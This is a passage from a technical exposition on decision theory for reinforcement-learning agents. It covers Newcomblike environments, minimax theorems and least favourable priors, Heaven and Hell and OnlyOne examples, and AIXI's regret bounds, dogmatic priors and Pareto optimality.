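The subjective environment depends on the other players' strategies, which have to stay fixed. A fixed strategy can still be complex. For example, a learning algorithm that changes its play after every round is a fixed rule from histories to moves. But if the opponent chooses its strategy as the best answer to the agent's strategy, and the agent does the same, neither environment is settled until the other is. Wyeth and colleagues point out that if both players try to solve this by running each other's programs, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so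 on forever. Game theorists usually avoid this regress by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. The strategies of Hutter's two minimax players form such an equilibrium.

### Opponents who react to the policy itself

An opponent that knows the agent's policy can still fit within the framework. Even the oblivious adversary of Ben-David and colleagues writes the list of requests after studying a description of the algorithm. Arora and colleagues give a more elaborate example using EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm that calculates the probability of choosing each arm from its past choices and losses. An adversary who sees those choices can repeat the calculation and set each arm's loss equal to its probability. EXP3 then drifts towards choosing all arms equally often and keeps losing at a steady rate.

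This adversary is still an ordinary environment, because its losses are a fixed function of past and present actions. If a different agent replaced EXP3, the adversary would still calculate what EXP3 would do given those past actions. The average loss of an agent that always pulled the same arm would fall towards zero.

The framework no longer fits when changing the policy changes the environment. Suppose an agent in the guessing game says heads with probability 0.6. An opponent who knows this can write a list of all tails, which limits the agent's expected reward to 0.4 per round. If the agent switches to always guessing tails, it gets 1 per round from the same list. But an opponent who also knows the new policy would write only heads, and the agent would get 0. V(π, ν) can be used to compare policies in one environment ν, but this opponent supplies a different environment for each policy.

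The percept probability ν(e_t | h_t a_t) does not take the policy π as an argument. Hutter models the agent and environment as two computers joined by tapes, each with a work tape that holds its "secrets" and that the other cannot read. An environment that reads the agent's policy breaks this rule. The probability of a history then no longer separates into one factor for the policy and one for the environment, because the environment's factor also depends on π.

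An environment that simulates the agent can react to what the agent would have done in other situations. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) studies such environments. Suppose a machine with two buttons shows a green lamp and rewards pressing left only if the agent would have pressed right had the lamp been red. Two agents with the same history can both press left and get different rewards because they would have acted differently on red. No ν(e_t | h_t a_t) can produce this difference, since it depends only on the history and the current action.

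The best-known example of this type is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

Whether this falls outside the framework depends on what the predictor predicts. Suppose it predicts the action itself and is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent does. Taking one box then brings $990,000 on average, and taking both brings $11,000. These probabilities depend only on the action, so this is an ordinary environment, and expectimax takes one box. Many causal decision theorists would object that the choice cannot change what is already in the box, but ν(e | a) is the same whether the action causes the percept or is only correlated with it. If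 the agent could see inside the opaque box before choosing, a percept would depend on a later action, and the environment would no longer be chronological.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study a predictor that knows the agent's policy, including its probabilities, but not the outcome of the agent's random choice. They consider this case more realistic for AI systems, because such systems can act pseudo-randomly while others know the probabilities from the source code. Their model, the Newcomblike decision process, is a Markov decision process in which rewards and transitions can depend on the policy as well as on the state and action.

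In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. Taking one box is therefore worth 10p, and taking both is worth 5 + 10p. Taking both is always better by 5 for a given policy. But the value of the whole policy is

p · 10p + (1 − p) · (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

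which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

A second example, Death in Damascus, is even harder to fit into the framework. The agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death, who knows the agent's policy, goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. If it stays with probability p, the policy's value is 20p(1 − p), which is 0 if the agent is certain to choose one city and 5 if it chooses each with equal probability. In an ordinary environment with one cycle, the value of a randomised policy is the weighted average of the values of the actions it mixes, which here would be 0 for every p.

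One way to fix this is to treat the choice of policy as the agent's action. If the agent submits a value of p and a machine carries it out, the agent faces an ordinary environment in which submitting p = 1/2 yields 5 on average. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Bell and colleagues suggest seeing a maker of self-driving cars as the leader and human drivers as the followers. Treating policies as actions makes the set of actions much larger, since the agent must choose in advance what to do after every possible history.

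The cars also show how an ordinary experiment can mislead. Suppose a car chooses at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving may do better. Once drivers know that such cars are always careful, they can cut in front of them more often. The experiment measures the effect of careful driving under a mixed policy, but the maker needs to know the effect of a policy of always driving carefully. Game theory usually assumes a best response, but drivers need not respond rationally, so Bell and colleagues let the environment react to the policy in any way.

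### How value-learning agents fare

Bell and colleagues study how standard learning algorithms behave in such environments. A value-based agent estimates the long-run reward from each action in each state, updates these estimates from experience, and increasingly prefers the action with the highest estimate. An ε-greedy agent takes that action except with a small probability ε, which shrinks over time. A softmax agent gives every action some chance, but favours actions with higher estimates more strongly as a "temperature" parameter falls.

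A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is a best action given that the agent follows that policy. Their central theorem applies to an agent whose choices become greedy in the limit and whose estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles down. If the agent's policy converges, the limit must be strongly ratifiable in every state that the agent visits infinitely often. Otherwise the agent would eventually estimate that another action was better and move away from the policy.

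In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. An agent that almost always takes one box earns about 10 per round, but finds that it earns about 15 when it occasionally tries taking both. If it settles on any policy, it settles on taking both boxes and earns 5 per round, although taking one box would earn it 10. The same learning algorithm would work in an ordinary environment, but it does badly here because it estimates the value of actions while the reward depends on the policy.

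An agent that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it takes are equally good under its policy. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, so the theorem no longer rules out settling on one box. Such an agent could keep taking one box because it never learns what it would get by taking both.

Every environment of this type whose rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but that policy may not be good. Suppose the agent plays a coordination game against an opponent who draws actions from the agent's own policy. Each player gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, with expected rewards of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively.

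The agent may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the even mixture is the only strongly ratifiable policy and the best one, but an ε-greedy agent never mixes evenly. In each round it chooses one city with probability 1 − ε, so its expected reward is 20ε(1 − ε), which falls to 0 as ε goes to 0. For softmax agents, Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which the policy almost surely never converges, because near the only ratifiable policy the agent learns to mix less evenly.

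Bell and colleagues got more encouraging results in simulations of a version of Death in Damascus where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy is to flee with probability 2/3, and softmax agents reached it reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough. The researchers also simulated rock–paper–scissors with a reward of −10 for a loss and 1 for a win, against an opponent that chose actions with the same probabilities as the agent. In this game, the agents kept switching between actions, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that these agents never settle.

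Even when a policy does not converge, the share of rounds in which the agent takes each action may still converge. For one-state problems and agents that become nearly deterministic, Bell and colleagues proved that all actions whose share does not shrink to zero must be equally good when the agent takes them with certainty. Both cities in Death in Damascus meet this condition, because choosing either with certainty is worth 0.

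A hostile opponent who knows the policy can be easier for a learner to handle than a predictor. In a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the policy and plays a best response to it, only a maximin policy can be ratifiable. A learner that settles on a ratifiable policy has therefore found one with the highest guaranteed value. In ordinary rock–paper–scissors against an opponent who knows the policy, some value-based agents learn to choose all three actions equally often.

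Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike, since most of a car's surroundings respond to its actions and not to its policy. Where policy-dependence matters, a learner can assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. Earlier work that they cite usually finds that such a learner converges to the best policy it considers. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) instead use an agent that plans for the worst environment in a set. In their test of Newcomb's problem, this agent takes only the opaque box.

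## When can a worst case over many environments be written as one distribution?

An opponent with a fixed way of playing is a single environment, and an agent that knows the distribution can plan against it. Often the agent knows only that its opponent is hostile. An unspecified opponent corresponds to a set of environments, one for each way it might play, and we need an argument to show that one distribution can replace the set.

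The statement "for every policy there is an environment in which it does badly" allows a different environment for each policy. The statement "there is an environment in which every policy does badly" is stronger, because the same environment must be bad for all of them.

In chess, no policy can get more than W, the result of perfect play on both sides, against Hutter's minimax opponent, and an agent that makes minimax moves gets at least W against any opponent. This one opponent therefore gives the worst case over all opponents. But chess players see each move before they answer it, and the result is different when the agent has to guess its opponent's move.

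### Predicting bits

Suppose someone writes down T bits in advance. The agent guesses each bit, then sees it, and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. The environment class contains 2^T deterministic environments, one for each sequence.

Take any deterministic predictor. Let the first bit be the opposite of its first guess, let the second bit be the opposite of the guess it makes after seeing the first, and so on. The predictor is wrong every time on this sequence, so its worst-case value is 0. But no single sequence defeats every predictor, because for each sequence some predictor gets all T bits right. With z for the sequence and π restricted to deterministic predictors,

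max over π of min over z of V(π, z) = 0, but min over z of max over π of V(π, z) = T.

Randomising on both sides closes this gap. An agent that guesses by tossing a fair coin is right with probability 1/2 on each bit of any sequence, so its expected reward is T/2 whichever sequence it faces. Giving all 2^T sequences equal weight produces an environment in which each bit is a fair coin toss, independent of everything that came before. Every policy has a value of T/2 under this single distribution, so no policy can guarantee more than T/2.

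The guarantee concerns the expected reward. With T = 100, the coin-tossing agent will usually get between 40 and 60 guesses right, but it could get them all wrong.

The agent could also toss one coin at the start and then guess all zeros or all ones. On a sequence with k ones, its expected reward is ½(T − k) + ½k = T/2, the same as before. But if the class also includes opponents who see past guesses before choosing the next bit, the first guess reveals all the others, and the agent's worst-case value for the whole game falls to 1/2. Tossing the coin again for each guess still guarantees an expected reward of T/2.

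Ryabko and Hutter consider environments in which an agent guesses the bits of an infinite sequence. An agent that knows the sequence can start guessing correctly at any time, however many errors it has made. But for every deterministic policy, some sequence makes it err at every step. They conclude in Claim 12 that no policy is self-optimizing for this class of environments, meaning that none achieves the best possible long-run average reward in all of them.

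Randomising does not change this. For any randomised policy, we can choose each bit to be the one the agent is less likely to guess, given the bits so far. The agent's expected average reward is then at most 1/2, even though 1 was possible. The class of sequences is uncountable, so no mixture can give every sequence a positive weight. Ryabko and Hutter use this example to show that they can't simply drop the assumption that the class is countable from their positive results.

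### Why randomising helps against a set

Following a randomised policy is equivalent to drawing an action for every possible history before cycle 1, then following the resulting deterministic policy. In a known environment, the value of the randomised policy is therefore a weighted average of the values of deterministic policies, so some deterministic policy does at least as well. For this reason, Ryabko and Hutter consider only deterministic policies.

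Against a set, the agent is trying to raise the lowest of several averages, and different policies may do badly in different environments. The earlier game with simultaneous moves is an example:

| Agent's action | Reward if the opponent goes left | Reward if the opponent goes right | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A with probability 0.2, otherwise B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

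If the agent plays A with probability p, it expects 2(1 − p) against left and 1 + 3p against right. Both equal 1.6 at p = 0.2. As the previous section showed, an opponent who goes left with probability 0.6 limits the agent to an expected 1.6, so the agent cannot guarantee more.

Randomising helps here because the opponent moves without knowing the result of the agent's toss, but it would not help if the opponent saw the agent's action first.

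If the environment is chosen after the policy is known, choosing it at random can't make the worst case any worse either, because any mixture is no worse for that policy than the worst single environment in it. In the bit problem, the uniform prior matters because we must choose it before knowing the policy.

### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved the general result in 1928. Suppose the lifetime, the sets of actions and percepts, and the environment class are all finite. There are then finitely many deterministic policies, and we can write their values in a table with a row for each policy and a column for each environment. A randomised policy puts weights on the rows, and a mixture ξ_w puts weights w on the columns. The theorem states that

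max over π of min over ν of V(π, ν) = min over w of max over π of V(π, ξ_w).

The left side is the worst-case value of a maximin policy, and the right side is the best policy's value in the hardest mixture.

It is easy to show that the left side cannot be larger. For any policy π and any weights w,

min over ν of V(π, ν) ≤ V(π, ξ_w) ≤ max over π′ of V(π′, ξ_w),

because an average is at least as large as its smallest term.

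For the other direction, suppose no policy can guarantee a reward of v. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its values in the different environments. Since the agent can mix any two policies, the set of these points contains the line segment between any two of them, which makes it convex. The points whose coordinates are all at least v form another convex set. The two sets do not meet, so a flat surface separates them.

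The equation of that surface gives each coordinate a coefficient. None of the coefficients can be negative. If one were, the second set would cross the surface, because it extends without limit in every positive direction. Dividing the coefficients by their sum turns them into prior weights under which every policy has an average value below v. A single prior with this property therefore exists whenever the agent can't guarantee v.

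On the two-button machines ν_1 and ν_2, for example, no policy guarantees 0.65, and equal weights keep every policy's average below that.

*On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) describes two main ways to prove minimax theorems, one using this kind of separation and the other using fixed points. Sion's theorem also covers values that are not linear in the weights, provided they meet weaker conditions on convexity and continuity.

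### The least favourable prior

Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treats decisions under uncertainty as a game in which Nature chooses the true distribution and an experimenter chooses a decision rule without knowing Nature's choice. Wald worked with expected losses, but the same results hold for rewards with the signs reversed. A prior is a randomised strategy for Nature, and a least favourable prior is one that makes the highest achievable expected reward as low as possible.

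Wald conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the experimenter's losses. But because the experimenter doesn't know Nature's choice, Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did.

A prior can also be least favourable to one rule. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Minimax Procedures* uses the phrase this way for a game in which Nature chooses its prior after seeing the statistician's rule. For the predictor that always guesses 0, such a prior puts all its weight on the sequence of ones. But an agent that knows this prior can get everything right by always guessing 1. The minimax theorem needs a prior that is hard for all policies at once.

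There can be more than one. If ν_1 has weight w and ν_2 has weight 1 − w, the best value in the mixture is the largest of

- 0.6, from pressing left twice
- 0.2 + 0.5w, from the best policy for ν_1
- 0.7 − 0.5w, from the best policy for ν_2.

This maximum is 0.6 for every w from 0.2 to 0.8 and higher outside that range, so every weight in the range is least favourable.

Wald proved that every minimax rule is optimal under every least favourable prior. In terms of rewards, let π_0 be a maximin policy with worst-case value v, and let ξ_0 be a least favourable prior. The policy gets at least v in every environment, so V(π_0, ξ_0) ≥ v. But v is also the most any policy can get under ξ_0, so π_0 is optimal under ξ_0. Therefore ξ_0 gives no weight to environments where π_0 gets more than v. For example, if we added a third machine that always gives a reward of 1, pressing left twice would get 2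 on it, so its weight would have to be 0.

But a policy that is optimal under a least favourable prior need not be maximin. Under the uniform prior on sequences, every policy has value T/2, so always predicting 0 is optimal, but its worst-case value is 0. In the game with actions A and B, the least favourable prior puts weight 0.6 on left. Both actions then have value 1.6, but always choosing A has a worst-case value of 0. Similarly, when ν_1 has weight 0.8, the best policy for ν_1 has value 0.6, the same as pressing left twice, but the worst-case value of the best policy for ν_1 is only 0.2.

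A single distribution can give the right guaranteed reward without determining a policy that guarantees it. If an expectimax agent with the uniform prior on sequences breaks ties by a fixed rule, it is a deterministic predictor, so some sequence makes it wrong every time. To find a policy that guarantees T/2, we still have to check each sequence separately. The prior does give the agent a consistent plan, whereas an agent that recomputes the worst case after each percept can change its plan partway through.

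A least favourable prior can also be useless for choosing a policy. If the class includes the earlier machine that never pays, a prior with all its weight on that machine is least favourable, and every policy is optimal under it. The minimax theorem also applies to expected regret relative to the best policy for each machine, because a policy's regret on a machine is a fixed number, the best value achievable there, minus the policy's own value. The prior that maximises regret puts no weight on the machine that never pays, because every policy has zero regret there.

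### Yao's principle

In 1977, the computer scientist Andrew Yao applied von Neumann's theorem to algorithms. Algorithms take the place of policies, inputs take the place of environments, and the aim is to minimise a cost such as running time. Yao's principle states that two costs are equal:

- the expected cost of the best randomised algorithm on its worst input
- the expected cost of the best deterministic algorithm on the hardest distribution of inputs.

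The second case needs only deterministic algorithms because the distribution is known.

By the minimax principle, a problem is hard for every randomised algorithm if there is one distribution of inputs that is hard for every deterministic algorithm. The University of Waterloo lecture notes *Minimax Principle* call this the easy direction, which is often mistaken for the whole principle. The full equality adds that some distribution always gives the best possible bound.

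One example in the notes is testing whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that its points split into two groups with no edges inside either group. Take 100 points in two groups of 50, with every possible edge between the groups. With probability 1/2, leave the graph like this. Otherwise, add one edge at random among the 2,450 pairs that lie within a group. A deterministic algorithm that checks 245 pairs for edges has at most a 10% chance of finding the extra edge when there is one. If it doesn't find the edge, its checks give the same results as on the bipartite graph, so it must give the same verdict. It therefore errs with probability at least 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. By the easy direction, every randomised algorithm that checks 245 pairs has an error probability of at least 0.45 on some graph.

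According to the University of Waterloo notes, the two sides are not equal in some models of computation. Equality can fail when an algorithm or agent cannot mix its strategies freely. Suppose one machine gives reward 1 only if the agent presses left twice, and another gives reward 1 only if it presses right twice. An agent that remembers its first press can choose it by a fair coin toss and then repeat it, which guarantees an expected reward of 1/2. An agent with no memory must choose each press independently, with the same probability p of pressing left. Its expected reward is p² on one machine and (1 − p)² on the other, so it can guarantee only 1/4. Under any prior over the two machines, however, it can get an expected reward of at least 1/2 by pressing the likelier machine's button twice. In the general agent framework, a policy may depend on the agent's past actions, so this problem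 does not arise.

The hard distribution may also depend on how much error the algorithm is allowed, since a distribution that is hard at one error level may be easy at another. Ben-David and Blais point this out in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* and prove a minimax theorem that gives distributions that remain hard across error levels.

### Infinite classes and infinite lifetimes

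If the lifetime is finite, the minimax theorem still holds for an infinite environment class. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the set of randomised policies is compact (here, bounded and containing its limits). Sion shows that only one of the theorem's two sets needs to be compact if the other conditions hold.

An infinite class of environments may have no least favourable prior. Suppose machine n gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise in a single cycle, whatever the agent does, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Priors on later and later machines bring the expected reward as close to 0 as we like, but no prior makes it exactly 0. Wald proved that a least favourable prior exists if the set of possible distributions is also assumed to be compact. The set in this example becomes compact if we add its limit, a machine that never gives a reward.

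With an infinite lifetime there are infinitely many deterministic policies, but discounting ensures that they satisfy Wald's condition. The condition is that, for any margin of error, there is a finite list of strategies such that every other strategy is within that margin of one on the list, whatever the opponent does. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two policies that agree for the first n cycles differ in value by at most γ^n/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that is less than 0.01 after 66 cycles. There are only finitely many ways to act in any fixed number of cycles, so the condition holds and the two sides of the theorem are equal.

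A random lifetime has the same effect. In *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014) study finite Markov decision processes that end with probability 1 − γ at each step, so the agent's expected total reward equals a discounted sum. Nature chooses a prior over the processes from a set of possible priors.

Without discounting, the equality can fail even when both sides randomise. In Wald's example, two players each name a positive integer, and the one with the larger number wins 1 from the other. An opponent who knows a player's randomised strategy can name a number large enough to win almost every time. A player can therefore guarantee only −1, but can get an expected reward arbitrarily close to 1 against any randomised strategy of the opponent that the player knows.

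An agent that maximises its long-run average reward can face the same difficulty. Suppose it can wait as long as it likes before pressing "stop", and gets reward 0 while it waits. In environment ν_b, it gets 1 in every cycle after stopping if it waited more than b cycles, and 0 otherwise. For any randomised policy, the probability of stopping after more than b cycles tends to 0 as b grows, so the agent can't guarantee an average reward above 0. But for any prior over b, it can bring its expected average reward as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough.

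With discounting, both sides are 0, because a prior on very large values of b delays any reward until it is negligible. Without discounting, the value jumps, because a long enough finite wait succeeds in any given ν_b but waiting forever earns nothing. Sion gives another example in which a jump creates a gap between 0 and 1, even though both players choose from a closed interval.

Another way to restore equality is to allow more general priors. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical Minimax Theorems via Nonstandard Analysis*, prove a minimax theorem for arbitrary statistical decision problems, using priors that can assign infinitesimal probabilities. From this they derive a theorem for bounded losses in which probabilities need to add up only over finitely many events. In the waiting problem, such a prior can give zero probability to every finite range of b, so no wait is long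 enough. This prior is not a mixture in the framework's sense, because it gives every individual environment zero weight. But an ordinary environment that never gives a reward has the same effect, and adding it to the class also restores equality.

Finding a worst-case prior can be difficult even when one exists. In the bit problem, symmetry identifies it as the uniform prior, which avoids having to compare the 2^1023 deterministic predictors that exist for just ten bits. In the game with actions A and B, the uniform prior is not the worst case, because it would let the agent get 2 by playing A, while the agent can guarantee only 1.6. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, note that worst-case priors are harder to specify for sequential decisions than for simple estimation problems. They studied exact and approximate solutions to several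 reinforcement learning problems and found that the worst-case prior depended on the setting and that the corresponding policies were more robust than policies based on a uniform prior.

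## What reward is guaranteed if nothing limits how hostile the environment is?

The highest reward an agent can be guaranteed over the class of all chronological environments is 0, because the class includes an environment that never gives any reward. Every policy earns 0 there and has no regret.

An agent can also earn nothing where a lot of reward was available, because it didn't know which environment it was in. Regret measures this second kind of failure, which is clearest in classes where every environment would reward an agent that knew which one it was in.

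### Heaven and Hell

Hutter gives an example with two environments, μ_0 and μ_1, and two actions, 0 and 1. In μ_0, choosing 0 in the first cycle leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and choosing 1 leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In μ_1, the outcomes are swapped. Later actions have no effect. An agent that knows which environment it is in collects a total reward of m, the highest possible.

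Every deterministic policy starts with either 0 or 1, so it earns m in one environment and 0 in the other. If the agent instead chooses 1 with probability p, its expected regret is pm in μ_0 and (1 − p)m in μ_1, and at least one of these is m/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin is therefore the best the agent can do. It guarantees an expected reward of m/2, with an expected regret of m/2, in both environments.

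No agent receives m/2, though. Half of the agents that toss the coin go to heaven, and the other half go to hell and earn nothing for the rest of their lives. The agent learns from its first reward which environment it is in, but by then the knowledge is useless because an agent in hell can't leave.

The regret also grows in proportion to the lifetime, so a longer life doesn't help. Leike therefore rules out sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the lifetime, as a standard for general environments.

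It gets much worse if the agent faces such a choice in every cycle. Let a hidden sequence of bits z_1…z_m specify the safe action in each cycle. The agent gets 1 per cycle until its first wrong action, and 0 from then on. Under the uniform prior over sequences, any policy is still out of hell after t cycles with probability 2^(−t), so its expected total reward is

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2^(−m) = 1 − 2^(−m).

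No policy can guarantee more than this, and tossing a coin in every cycle achieves it. The agent is therefore guaranteed less than one unit of reward over its whole life, although m units were available. In the earlier bit-prediction problem, the sequence was just as well hidden, but each error lost the agent only one unit of reward, so it was guaranteed half of the total.

### One right action among many

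An agent can also do badly without falling into a trap. In Hutter's OnlyOne example, one of N possible actions always gives a reward of 1, and the others always give 0. The class contains one environment for each possible choice of the rewarded action. The agent can try actions until it finds the rewarded one, then repeat it forever.

Until it succeeds, a deterministic agent tries the N actions in a fixed order, so it makes at least N − 1 errors in the environment where the winning action comes last. Trying the actions in a random order reduces the expected number of errors to (N − 1)/2. The average reward still tends to 1 over an infinite lifetime, but in a short lifetime the errors can fill every cycle. With a million actions and 1,000 cycles, an agent that tries actions in a random order has an expected total reward of about 0.5.

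| Environment class | Reward if the agent knows its environment | Highest guaranteed expected reward | Lowest possible worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heaven and Hell | m | m/2 | m/2 |
| A possible trap in every cycle | m | 1 − 2^(−m) | m − 1 + 2^(−m) |
| OnlyOne, with m ≥ N | m | m − (N − 1)/2 | (N − 1)/2 |

Hutter used OnlyOne to show that an environment can have low Kolmogorov complexity and still take very long to learn. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on some fixed universal computer. A string of a million ones has a short program, while a typical random string of a million bits has none much shorter than itself. Similarly, the complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is the length of the shortest program that computes ν, and it sets the environment's weight in AIXI's mixture.

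In sequence prediction, low complexity guarantees few errors. Suppose a predictor gives each deterministic sequence a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the sequence's complexity, and always guesses the bit predicted by the sequences with more total weight. The weights add up to at most 1. Each time the predictor is wrong, the sequences that predicted the wrong bit are eliminated, and they held at least half of the remaining weight. After n errors, at most 2^(−n) is left. But the true sequence is never eliminated, so at least 2^(−K) is left, where K is its complexity, and n can't exceed K.

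In OnlyOne, each error eliminates only one candidate action. Specifying the winning action among N takes about log₂ N bits, unless it has some special pattern, so the environment's complexity K(μ) is about log₂ N, and N is about 2^K(μ). If N is 2^20, or roughly a million, K(μ) is about 20 bits. A predictor makes at most about 20 errors on a sequence of that complexity, but an agent searching for the winning action can make a million. An error bound that depends only on complexity must therefore grow like 2^K(μ). Hutter doesn't count this against any particular agent, because no unbiased agent could do better.

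Such a bound can still be useful if the agent receives hints. Suppose that after k cycles its percepts contain most of the information about μ, perhaps because a label on the machine names the right button. The bound on further errors then depends on the length of the shortest program for μ given the history so far. If that length is 3 bits, the bound is of the order of 2³, so the agent needs no long search.

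### What AIXI's mixture guarantees

AIXI's class of environments contains Heaven and Hell, OnlyOne and the environment that never gives any reward, so AIXI can't have a positive worst-case value. The hope is that it does well in the environment it is actually in.

Scale values to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI's policy π_ξ has the highest value in its mixture ξ, which means that

Σ over ν of w(ν) · V(π_ξ, ν) ≥ Σ over ν of w(ν) · V(π, ν) for every policy π.

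To see what this implies for one environment μ, let G be the weighted sum of AIXI's regrets over the whole class. No regret is negative, so the term for μ is at most G. Dividing by the weight of μ, which is roughly 2^(−K(μ)), gives

regret in μ ≤ G / w(μ) ≈ 2^K(μ) · G.

The bound again contains an exponential factor, and G is too large to offset it. Suppose each half of the Heaven and Hell pair has a 20-bit program. Whatever AIXI does first, its regrets in the two halves add up to 1, so the pair alone contributes 2^(−20) to G. The bound for an environment with a 50-bit program is then at least 2^30, about a billion. Regret can never exceed 1, so the bound places no limit on AIXI's regret in that environment.

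*From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the prior, but that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment.

AIXI learns to predict the value of the policy it follows in any environment in its class. Leike shows that if the agent keeps following a policy π in the true environment μ, the mixture's estimate of π's future value converges to the correct one with probability 1, for every π and every μ in the class. This result doesn't cover policies the agent doesn't follow. If AIXI wrongly believes that another policy is worse, it may never try that policy and never find out, so it can keep getting a poor reward even though it predicts that reward accurately.

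### Fear of hell

How badly AIXI can perform depends on its prior. The prior uses K, which is defined relative to a universal computer, and any universal computer can be chosen. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad choice can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

Take a computable policy π, such as always pressing left, and a small positive number ε. Let ρ be an environment that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. Let ξ′ be a new mixture with weight 1/2 on ρ and weight ε/2 on ξ. AIXI's weights are allowed to add up to less than 1, and ξ′ still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it is as valid a universal mixture as ξ.

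While the agent follows π, ρ and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees. No percept can shift the weights, which stay in the ratio 1 to ε. At each step the agent compares two options:

- Following π is worth whatever ξ predicts for π, because ρ and ξ agree about it.
- Deviating is worth 0 under ρ and at most 1 under ξ, so at most ε/(1 + ε) overall.

The agent therefore follows π whenever it expects a reward of more than ε from it. With ε = 0.01, it won't try anything else unless the reward it expects from π falls to about 1% of the maximum. Leike and Hutter call a prior that has this effect dogmatic. The agent is reasoning correctly, because deviating is a terrible gamble given its beliefs, and it could only find out that those beliefs are wrong by deviating.

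This can happen in very easy environments. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic AIXI can stay forever on any arm that gives some reward. In sequence prediction, it can follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, for an average reward of 1/3 per cycle, when coin tossing would average 1/2. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because a threat to later rewards doesn't affect it.

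Pure prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of computer. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the original computer's programs on the dogmatic one takes about log₂(1/ε) extra bits. For ε = 0.01 that is 7 bits, so a predictor might make about seven more errors in total. The same change can determine an acting agent's behaviour for life, because a dogmatic agent never sees what a different action would have brought, whereas a predictor sees the correct bit whatever it guessed. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that the bound on a predictor's errors, though finite, can be arbitrarily large for a particular sequence.

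Another of Leike and Hutter's priors makes AIXI indifferent between actions. With two actions and a lifetime of m cycles, they choose a computer whose programs all begin with m extra bits, one for each cycle. Each bit determines whether the computer swaps the two actions in that cycle. All 2^m patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the agent's choices don't affect the percepts it expects. Every policy is therefore optimal under this prior, just as every way of guessing was equally good under the uniform prior on bit sequences.

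These results also affect a measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, which scores a policy by its value in ξ. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built with one universal mixture can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when its score is computed with another. A policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable mixture.

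Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these computers are unnatural choices, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural computer that would rule them out. We could require the computer to have a short description on some reference computer, but then we would have to choose the reference computer. Another attempt relied on a stable distribution over computers, based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

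### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality may be a standard that doesn't need a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal.

Pareto optimality can rule out bad policies in a small class of environments. On each of the two-button machines ν_1 and ν_2, pressing left and then right is worth 0.5, while pressing left twice is worth 0.6, so pressing left and then right is not Pareto optimal.

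Leike and Hutter show, however, that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose some policy π′ beats π, doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must first choose different actions after some history h. Consider an environment that reproduces the percepts in h and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever if it doesn't. This environment is computable, so it is in the class, and π does better in it than π′, which contradicts the assumption that π′ beats π.

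For the policy "left, then right", this protective environment is a machine that gives a reward of 0.4 for left and leaves the lamp dark, as before, and then gives 1 for right and 0 for left. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments". Each is a delayed version of Heaven and Hell with a finite number of states, so the theorem also holds for much smaller classes than AIXI's. Leike later extended the theorem to policies that randomise. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is a policy of always pressing left, so Pareto optimality is no reason to recommend AIXI.

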